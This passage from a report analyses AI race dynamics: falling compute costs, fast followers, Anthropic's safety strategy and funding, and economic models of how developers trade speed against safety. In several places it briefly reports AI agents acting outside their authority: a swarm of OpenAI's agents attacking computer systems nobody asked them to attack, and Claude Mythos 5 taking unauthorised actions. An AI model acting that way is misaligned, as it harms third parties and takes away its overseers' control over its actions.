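The main objection to this view is that high costs don't keep anyone out for long. The cost of training the best model rises, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) give the example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The fall came from better chips and better algorithms.

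They describe two effects of this trend. The access effect is that each year more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that each year a developer with a given budget can build a better model. Leaders also gain from the performance effect, so they can stay ahead as others reach the level they have just passed. The basic model leaves out that leaders have also raised their budgets faster than anyone else, which widens their lead.

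Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability every eight months. If that pace continued, and chips kept improving by 49% a year, a capability that costs $1 billion to reach today would cost about $240 million in a year and $13 million in three. For any one capability, then, high costs would only delay the scenario with 1,000 builders and a 63% risk.

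Fast followers are developers that reach a capability later than the leader and much more cheaply. The best-known case is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but argue that anyone can now use that research to build a similar model for about $5 million.

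They put the followers about six months behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

Suppose a leading developer finds that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and decides to withhold it. If the average lag holds, a follower will have a comparable model about seven months later. If the follower publishes the weights without testing for the same danger, nobody can withdraw them. Pilz and colleagues consider a worse case, in which a leader correctly judges that a model would be uncontrollable and doesn't deploy it. As costs fall, someone else becomes much more likely to build one eventually.

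The three state laws offer little protection here. Training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. MiniMax and Z.ai earned far less than the $500 million revenue threshold in 2025. Even Chinese companies that met the thresholds might be beyond the reach of an American state.

Still, the leaders' caution helps if others use the delay well. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread. During this period, a developer can warn governments and help them prepare. For hacking, the leader's better model might find and fix software flaws before the followers' models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, because even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

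A long critical period also requires the leader to keep its lead. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect private advances in algorithms to widen the gap and the release of model weights to narrow it. Caution can also narrow the gap if leaders shift effort from capabilities to safety and followers don't. A leader seven months ahead could delay a model for three months and still be first, but it couldn't do this for every model unless it kept regaining the lost time.

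### Few rivals, close together

A few builders could race hard even without followers. The risk of waiting depends more on how close a developer's nearest rival is than on how many rivals it has. A leader with nine competitors, all at least 18 months behind, can spend six months on tests without losing its lead. If there are only two developers and they are a month apart, either one would expect to end up behind the other if it spent that long on tests.

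The frontier in late 2024 looked more like the second case. Korinek and Vipra calculate from user ratings that OpenAI's best model would beat the best model from Anthropic, the fourth-placed developer, only about 58% of the time. All four leading developers had released or updated their top model within the previous three months, and OpenAI had repeatedly released an update soon after losing first place. Developers that time their releases in response to a rival's have less time to wait for test results, though this evidence doesn't prove that anyone cut testing.

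It is also unclear whether having fewer competitors would help. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) predicts that the results of its model would not depend much on the number of providers, and economists still disagree about whether competition makes banks more reckless.

A long lead would give a developer more time, but it would create other dangers. Korinek and Vipra describe how such a lead might arise when a developer uses the best internal models to build the next generation faster. If this advantage compounds, the developer could leave everyone else behind. It could then be as careful as it wanted, but it would also have, in their view, unprecedented economic and political power. Everyone else would depend on its judgement about how much caution was enough.

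Concentration also weakens some of the pressures meant to keep large developers careful. A bad reputation harms a company less when its customers have no alternative. A government that relies on two or three developers for its own systems may hesitate to punish them. And if those developers use similar methods, they may all miss the same flaw. The usual remedies for concentration conflict with safety too. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could promote competition by requiring leading developers to share research results and by encouraging open models, but they recognise that both could spread dangerous capabilities. Either policy would also help followers catch up sooner, which would shorten the critical period.

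## The case that a careful company can attract the capital it needs

On the third view, a careful company can raise as much money as a careless one. The few developers that can afford to work at the frontier may therefore include some careful ones, which may influence the rest. The main example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for this view in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

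### The race to the top

Amodei wants AI developers to compete to be safer, in a "race to the top", rather than cut back on safety to keep up with each other, in a race to the bottom. In his view, a company can show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, and market pressure will then push its rivals to adopt them. The term doesn't refer to a rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

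Amodei's most detailed example is recruitment. Many of the people who joined Anthropic chose it because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. If he is right, caution can save a developer money as well as cost it, because a company that researchers want to join needn't outbid its rivals for each of them. Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about them.

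Amodei concedes that the theory contains a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks a company further back can still have some effect. But a company that wants the full effect has to stay at the frontier, so it has to raise about as much money as its rivals do.

Amodei also doesn't expect competition alone to produce enough caution. In September he called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and pace, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Amodei wrote that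 a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a developer slowing down alone would sacrifice some. In November he proposed laws to require risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve later ones. In effect, he relies on the market only for the cheaper precautions and on governments for the rest.

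### What rivals have copied

Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier models in September 2023, describing how it would assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It later said it had hoped other companies would introduce similar policies. Eleven have done so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. Some may have been responding to governments rather than to Anthropic, and publishing a framework costs a company fairly little.

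Embedded evaluators are a clearer case. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, Sam Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026).

Anthropic's framework once included a promise to stop training a sufficiently dangerous model unless the company could be certain it would be safe. Rivals did not match this promise, the most demanding in the framework, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor quoted one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. GovAI thought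 it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep promises it wouldn't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What investors paid for

Some of Anthropic's first investors cared about AI safety before it was a business. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, led a $124 million round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also gave money to AI safety, led a $580 million round in 2022. These rounds are the best evidence that some investors will fund a company because it is careful. But together they would have covered only about five weeks of Anthropic's computing bill for 2025.

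The later money came from more ordinary investors. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia. Quartz (2026) reported that cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of this, and that the company was valued at $380 billion in February. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion.

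In November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, in what the Associated Press called the biggest stock market listing ever. The first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The table compares these valuations with revenue, in billions of dollars.

| | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 380 | 9 (end of 2025) | 42 |
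| May 2026 | 965 | 47 | 21 |
| November 2026 | 1,750 | 67 (third quarter, times four) | 26 |

The February ratio is somewhat too high because revenue had grown since December. Even with that overstatement, revenue grew faster than the valuation over the year, so revenue growth is more than enough to explain the higher valuation. Every price in the table could still include a premium for safety, but the figures can be explained without one.

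Analysts also explain Anthropic's value mainly by its sales. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 for quality and OpenAI 4.8, and pointed to Anthropic's revenue, share of business customers and sales per dollar raised. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on selling to businesses.

Investors' remarks suggest that some tolerate Amodei's views on risk. The Information interviewed several for an article that appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). At a meeting with investors and advisers, someone suggested a campaign to publicize AI's benefits, for example in drug discovery. Amodei refused on the spot because he thought the matter was too close to a question of human survival. One investor called him more like a religious leader than a chief executive, and others complained that he ignored experienced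 advice about serious threats to the company. The article also reports that before OpenAI trained GPT-3, Amodei's safety team there worried that the model might turn out to be AGI, which delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months.

Safety might still have attracted capital indirectly, by winning customers. In a pitch to investors, inter.capital claims that Anthropic's legal form and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and health care. This is marketing, and surveys asking buyers how much safety mattered compared with price and performance would be much better evidence. Anthropic's prospectus offers an indirect clue, since it shows existing customers spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). A reputation for safety may help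 win a first contract, but an increase that large suggests that customers found the product useful.

Customers also want safety that protects their own business. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data or invent figures. It gains much less from a filter that stops strangers from designing a virus, or from a delay to the next model. So even if safety attracts customers, they may pay for reliability and leave the developer to cover most of the cost of guarding against catastrophes.

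Anthropic's funding therefore supports a modest version of the third view, in which investors will back a careful company that is growing very fast. Anthropic's investors even accepted an arrangement that leaves the founders with just over half of the ordinary votes. But they might not have backed a careful company with average growth.

### Choices that cost sales or lead

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI later judged that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June, after most customers had waited about two months, Anthropic put a model of the same class,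 Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Investors didn't seem to mind the wait for Mythos. The $65 billion round closed while the model was not yet on the market, though Anthropic said the same day that all customers would get Mythos-class models "in the coming weeks" (Nolan, 2026).

How much Anthropic lost in sales by restricting Mythos isn't public. The restriction didn't stop it from growing, since its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to prospectus figures reported by 虎嗅网. If a general release would have added 10% to second-quarter sales, the restriction cost about $1.2 billion. The loss would have been smaller if Anthropic was short of chips, because it would have had to take capacity from other paying customers to serve Mythos. A shortage is plausible, since Anthropic said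 in May that it needed more computing to meet growing demand.

A dispute with the American government may be more expensive. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. But investors had put $65 billion into the company three months after the dispute began.

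Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. It was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals', and mentions that demand may dip in summer. The halt to new features may have contributed too, but a company whose revenue grows 45% in three months can still afford a good deal of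 caution.

Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, thinks Anthropic's conduct is evidence against this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's exchange with Amodei. Calvin's complaints include $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the abandoned promise to stop, and a draft federal bill that would override parts of state safety laws. Amodei called the computing and research spending ordinary business, defended the changed promise as necessary flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He also listed costly choices Anthropic had made, including delaying Mythos, strictly filtering against biological misuse, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost a lot, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. If so, those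 choices are weak evidence that Anthropic would make other sacrifices voluntarily.

### Objections

Some critics think a careful entrant mostly adds another competitor to the race. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. He considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can influence its rivals from second place. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a longtime AI risk researcher, is unsure whether it is moral to build such a technology because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

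Anthropic argues that powerful AI is probably coming regardless, so it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to others. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes this argument, but also points out that Anthropic opposed a stronger Californian safety bill in 2024 before endorsing the weaker SB 53.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 18.5%. Adding a fifth developer with a 2% chance raises the total to 20.2%, and its example would have to cut each rival's risk to about 4.5% to offset this. If competition from the newcomer also made the others hurry, raising their risk to 5.5%, its example would have to reduce their risk by twice as much. But if the newcomer's staff and money would otherwise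 have gone to a fifth developer with a 5% risk, the total without the newcomer would have been 22.6%, so it lowers the total risk even if nobody copies it. Rising costs make this last case somewhat more likely, because investors who can fund only a few frontier developers have to choose between them.

A different objection is that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. He also read its core business plan as recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. Amodei's essays propose limiting that process. A month later, Anthropic did take some steps alone. It delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks and promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier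 model for capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks such steps are far too small. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, under the group's model, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, so even an industry-wide American slowdown probably wouldn't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

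Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though his plan includes global coordination. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland is right about the time needed, his objection is serious for the race to the top, because the theory depends on researchers and customers who can choose between developers. A Chinese company that hires and sells mostly at home has less reason to care what Anthropic's recruits think.

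### What would count against the race to the top

If the theory is right, rivals will copy even burdensome practices. OpenAI now releases some models to selected partners first and has paused some training, which fits the prediction, but it disclosed its pause before Anthropic disclosed its own and was also responding to a serious incident at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators will be a better test, because Altman promised them in direct response to Amodei's promise. The theory would look weaker if OpenAI gave its evaluators much less access than its employees have, or dropped the idea when they reported something embarrassing. It would look weaker still if other developers cited Anthropic's abandoned promise when they loosened their own.

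If investors regularly offered better terms to the less careful of two developers with similar growth, caution would be a handicap that Anthropic's sales have so far hidden. If Anthropic's growth stalled, it might start releasing models like Mythos without the wait, which would suggest that its caution had depended on that growth.

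## What models of an AI race predict when computing becomes dearer

All three views depend on how developers respond to each other. If one developer spends more on safety, its rivals might do the same, or they might take the chance to get ahead. Economists model such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. They can then study how the equilibrium changes when computing gets more expensive or a competitor leaves.

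### The number of teams

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each of n teams has a skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, so e measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

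Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more than losing to an equally safe rival. But its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(en). (If that comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety.)

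With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 80% with five teams and 50% with two. Computing has no price in this model, so rising costs reduce the risk mainly by removing teams. Higher costs might also widen the gap in skill between rich and poor developers, which would raise μ and leave teams with less to gain from skimping on safety.

The result can reverse when each team knows its own skill but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the formula gives a risk of about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

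Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that more rivals can reduce the risk for a different reason. In this model, the least restrained developer determines the risk for everyone, so a new developer that is no more reckless than the rest does not itself add to the risk. Adding a developer also makes a small loosening of safety less likely to decide who wins. The gain from loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This factor is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. If the prize is small compared with the loss from a disaster, a race between two developers is the most reckless kind, though a single developer would be more careful than either of them.

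The other developers lower their safety standards to match the most reckless one's, because being more careful would hurt their chances of winning without lowering the risk. In such an industry, rising computing costs would help most if they drove out the most reckless developer. If they drove out a careful one instead, the remaining developers could become more reckless.

### The price of computing

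Jensen and colleagues put the price of computing into the model itself. As described earlier, a developer that uses P units of compute for performance and S for safety gets performance p = B·P^β and safety s = A·S^α / p^θ. Here s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. Developer i wins the race with probability qᵢ, which is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. In the main version any developer can cause a disaster, and the chance σ that none does is the product of sᵢ/(1 + sᵢ) over all of them. Each developer then maximises

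uᵢ = σqᵢ − (1 − σ)dᵢ − r(Pᵢ + Sᵢ),

where the prize for winning is 1, dᵢ is what a disaster would cost the developer and r is the price of a unit of compute.

The equilibrium has no simple formula, so Jensen and colleagues computed it numerically. Their program starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each developer's choice with its best response to the others' last choices, until the choices stop changing. The researchers accepted a claim if it held for every set of parameters they tested, which is strong evidence about the model but not a proof.

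Their first claim is that, when developers are identical, a higher price of computing makes everyone safer if and only if θ > α/β. Substituting the formula for p into the formula for s gives s = (A/B^θ)·S^α·P^(−βθ), so multiplying both kinds of compute by c multiplies s by c^(α − βθ). Developers buy less computing when its price rises, which makes them safer exactly when the exponent is negative, meaning θ > α/β.

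With α = β = 0.5, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies s by about 1.19 if θ is 0.5, and by about 0.71 if θ is 2. Suppose two developers each start with s = 9, so the chance of a disaster is 19%, and then halve both kinds of compute because prices rise. The chance of a disaster rises to about 22% if θ is 0.5 and falls to about 14% if θ is 2.

More expensive computing therefore helps if safety needs a growing share of compute as models become more capable. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, matches the formula.

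The claim is about the price of a unit of computing, which has been falling even as frontier models cost more to build. In this model, the last few years therefore look like a fall in r, and danger rises along with total spending under the same condition that makes a higher unit price helpful. If safety compute grew fivefold a year, as frontier training compute does, s would rise by about half each year if θ were 0.5 and fall by more than half if θ were 2.

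A bigger market has the same effect as cheaper chips. If the prize and the losses from a disaster both doubled, developers would behave as if the cost of computing, r, had halved. A tax on chips, an export control or a shortage would raise r itself.

### Subsidies for one developer

A government, cloud provider or investor can also make computing cheaper for a single developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as one wants, provided the developer would lose something in a disaster. The subsidized developer gets so far ahead that nobody can compete, and can then use its cheap compute for safety. But a developer that wants a more capable model for its own sake, not just to win, might keep spending on performance.

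Unless θ is low, a modest subsidy that lowers one developer's computing price makes the industry less safe. The industry gets safer only once that developer's advantage is very large, because competitors that are only a little behind can still hope to catch up by cutting corners on safety.

Whether the subsidy should go to the most careful developer depends on why that developer is careful. It may be careful because it believes safety is harder to achieve than its rivals think. In that case, if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising this developer is safer than subsidising a rival when their beliefs are far enough apart. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising the rival may be safer. If every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful one may not be safer even when their beliefs are far apart.

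A developer may instead be careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster. In one of the paper's examples, one developer expects to lose twice as much as the other, and halving the price of computing for the less careful developer is safer than halving it for the careful one at every value of θ shown. The less careful developer is quicker to cut corners when it falls behind, so helping its rival makes it more dangerous. If it gets the subsidy itself, it has less reason to cut corners, and the careful developer gives up less safety to keep up. Under other parameters, subsidising the careful developer is safer.

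This is a problem for the third view, that careful companies can raise the money they need. Investors who fund Anthropic instead of a less careful company give it something like a subsidy. In this model, a subsidy clearly helps only if it puts Anthropic far ahead, or if its rivals are much less careful and only the winner can cause a disaster. However, the model assumes that developers value safety only because a disaster would hurt them. A developer that cared about safety above all might use the money differently.

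When one developer gets twice the performance from the same compute and θ is fairly high, subsidising that developer is safer than subsidising the weaker one, because it eases some of the competitive pressure on the leader. At still higher values of θ, subsidising nobody is safest. Jensen's summary suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than cheaper computing alone.

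### Bigger budgets for fewer firms

If rising costs force some firms out, those that remain may have more money each. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study the effects of the number of firms and of their resources separately. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. Gan, whose work on safety research is described earlier, notes that the firms make this choice only once. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, which raises the risk.

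In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises it when there are more.

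Impatience may explain this reversal. A firm's incentive to hurry is the value of winning now minus the value of staying in the race. Suppose winning now is worth 10, and the firm's place in the race will be worth 2 on average when AGI arrives. Because arrival is years away, an impatient firm values that place at only 1 today, so its incentive is 9. Bigger budgets bring arrival closer, which might raise the place's value today to 1.5. The incentive then falls to 8.5, and the firm puts more of its budget into safety. But if the place will be worth −2 when AGI arrives, the same change lowers its value today from −1 to −1.5. The incentive rises from 11 to 11.5, and the firm hurries more.

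If rising costs make some firms leave and the rest have bigger budgets, both changes reduce risk when the number of firms left is below the critical number. If it is still above that number, having fewer firms reduces risk but the bigger budgets increase it. If chip prices rise and budgets stay the same, each firm can buy less computing, which raises risk when there are few firms and lowers it when there are many. The five or so frontier developers could be on either side of the critical number, depending on how likely doom is and how much they would lose from it.

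Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both speed and safety. In the model, a public project that puts safety first also has benefits, and it could encourage private developers to be more careful. A private firm might achieve something similar by credibly committing to spend more on safety and move more slowly. Its rivals should then slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

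### What a head start is worth

But one firm's promise may not achieve much, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In Gan's model, each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. The race runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster at any developer destroys the value of all developers, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize.

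A developer accepts one more month of delay only if this cuts the total hazard, meaning the danger added up over the whole race, by at least

Nρ + κ(N − 1)w.

N is the number of developers, ρ is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and w is the prize's share of the industry's value. In the baseline, with three developers, the hurdle is 0.75% for discounting plus 7.5% for the prize, or about 8.3%. If a rule set the same research share for every developer, the hurdle would be only ρ, or 0.25%. Such a rule would not change anyone's odds of winning, and it would reflect all of the danger to the industry, whereas a developer acting alone considers only its own share.

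Gan's baseline is a scenario, not an estimate. It uses an 18-month race with a 75% risk of disaster, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets κ so that three developers would race at that speed.

| | Compute used for capability research | Length of race | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
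| Four or five developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, head start half as important | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the baseline risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

Halving the importance of a head start reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three developers. This weakens the case for concentration. Expensive computing might remove a developer, but it might also make a head start more important if developers that fall behind can't afford to catch up. If κ doubled as the number of developers fell from three to two, the hurdle would rise to 9.5%, and the two would race harder than the three had.

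Computing costs could also affect the discount rate, which is 3% a year in Gan's baseline. If developers had to satisfy investors who wanted 30%, the part of the hurdle due to discounting would rise from 0.75% to 7.5%, which is as much as the prize adds. Through this pressure effect, even a common rule designed to maximise the developers' own returns would allow a faster race.

If only one of the three developers slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule. When one of N developers slows only slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a developer's value, and speed up if it is worth less. A single rival therefore always slows down, while in a race of five the prize must be worth more than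 15 times the rest for rivals to do so. This suggests that a careful developer may have more influence in an industry with few developers, even if nobody copies its practices to attract staff or customers.

Devoting more compute to safety without limiting speed also leaves the risk high. If all three developers raised safety research to 25% of their compute and put the other 75% into capability research, the risk would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same level of safety research. Gan reaches the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

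In this model, complete openness would be as effective as a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Whether a bigger disaster deters anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers might not slow down even if a disaster would be severe. In the paper's model, two developers are close to AGI, and whichever deploys first takes the prize V. The system is safe with probability h, and otherwise both suffer a loss of D. Deploying costs I. The first to deploy has an expected payoff of hV − (1 − h)D − I, and the other has −(1 − h)D. The expected loss from a disaster is the same for both, so it cancels out when a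 developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is more than I/h, however large D is.

But the leader can expect a net gain only if V exceeds (I + (1 − h)D)/h. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because developers in it deploy even though they expect a net loss.

For example, suppose deployment costs $40 billion, the system is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each developer $1 trillion. A developer would deploy first for any prize above $50 billion, but would expect an overall loss unless the prize was above $300 billion. The suicide region is the range between those two figures. If the cost of deployment doubled, the region would run from $100 billion to $350 billion. More expensive computing would make developers wait for a bigger prize, but the range of prizes for which they deploy at an expected loss would be just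 as wide.

The cost deters only a developer that hasn't yet spent the money. If a developer had already spent $36 billion of the $40 billion on training, deploying would cost only $4 billion more, and any prize above $5 billion would justify it. High costs can therefore stop a developer from starting without making it more reluctant to release a finished model.

A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to go first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". If the developer in the example believed that its rival's system was only 70% likely to be safe, it would think that deploying first prevented $100 billion of expected losses. That is more than the $40 billion cost, so it would deploy even with no prize. Tan cites the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

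Tan proposes making developers liable for disasters or having them share the prize. In the example, giving the second developer about 45% of the prize would remove the suicide region. Liability would have to reach twice the loss one developer suffers. Nobody could collect it after an existential disaster, so it would have to work by deterrence.

The size of the disaster cancels out only because a developer that waits can't make the outcome any safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption and reaches a nearly opposite result. In its model, two firms see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves steadily, and there is danger whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both possible equilibria. When the danger is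 high, holding back is the only equilibrium.

Holding back is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster and when firms discount the future less, so impatient investors make it harder in this model too. It is also harder when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that stops holding back can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

### Missing costs and measurements

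These models mostly assume a fixed set of developers and don't include fundraising. Jensen and colleagues don't allow developers to enter or leave the race, so their model can show a pressure effect but not a selection effect.

To produce selection, the model would need to let developers leave, set a minimum amount of computing for a competitive AI system, and make it harder for some developers than others to raise the money. Letting developers leave wouldn't be enough on its own. If we ignore safety, each of n identical developers spends β(n − 1)/n² of the prize on computing, whatever the price of computing. With four developers and β = 0.5, each spends about 9% of the prize for a 25% chance of winning it. If the price of computing doubles, each developer buys half as much and still expects a profit, so nobody leaves.

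The effect of a uniform price change depends mainly on βθ/α, the exponent for how fast safety compute must grow as performance compute grows to keep the odds of disaster constant. Researchers could estimate it by training models of several sizes and recording how much safety compute each needed to keep dangerous behaviour in tests below a fixed rate. If ten times the performance compute required more than ten times the safety compute, the exponent would be above 1, and cheaper computing would make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, but this may be weak evidence about the odds of disaster with much more capable models.

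How quickly customers switch when a rival releases a better model might indicate what a head start is worth, and the returns that investors demand roughly indicate a developer's discount rate. It would be harder to find out whether each developer adds its own risk or the most reckless one determines the risk for the whole industry. Yet the answer could determine whether the industry becomes safer when a careful competitor leaves.

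The models also treat waiting too simply, because real developers may have to keep paying for computing while they wait. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pay nothing for development, and a developer that slows down in Gan's model loses time and some of its chance at the prize, but no money.

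## What a delay costs a developer with large computing commitments

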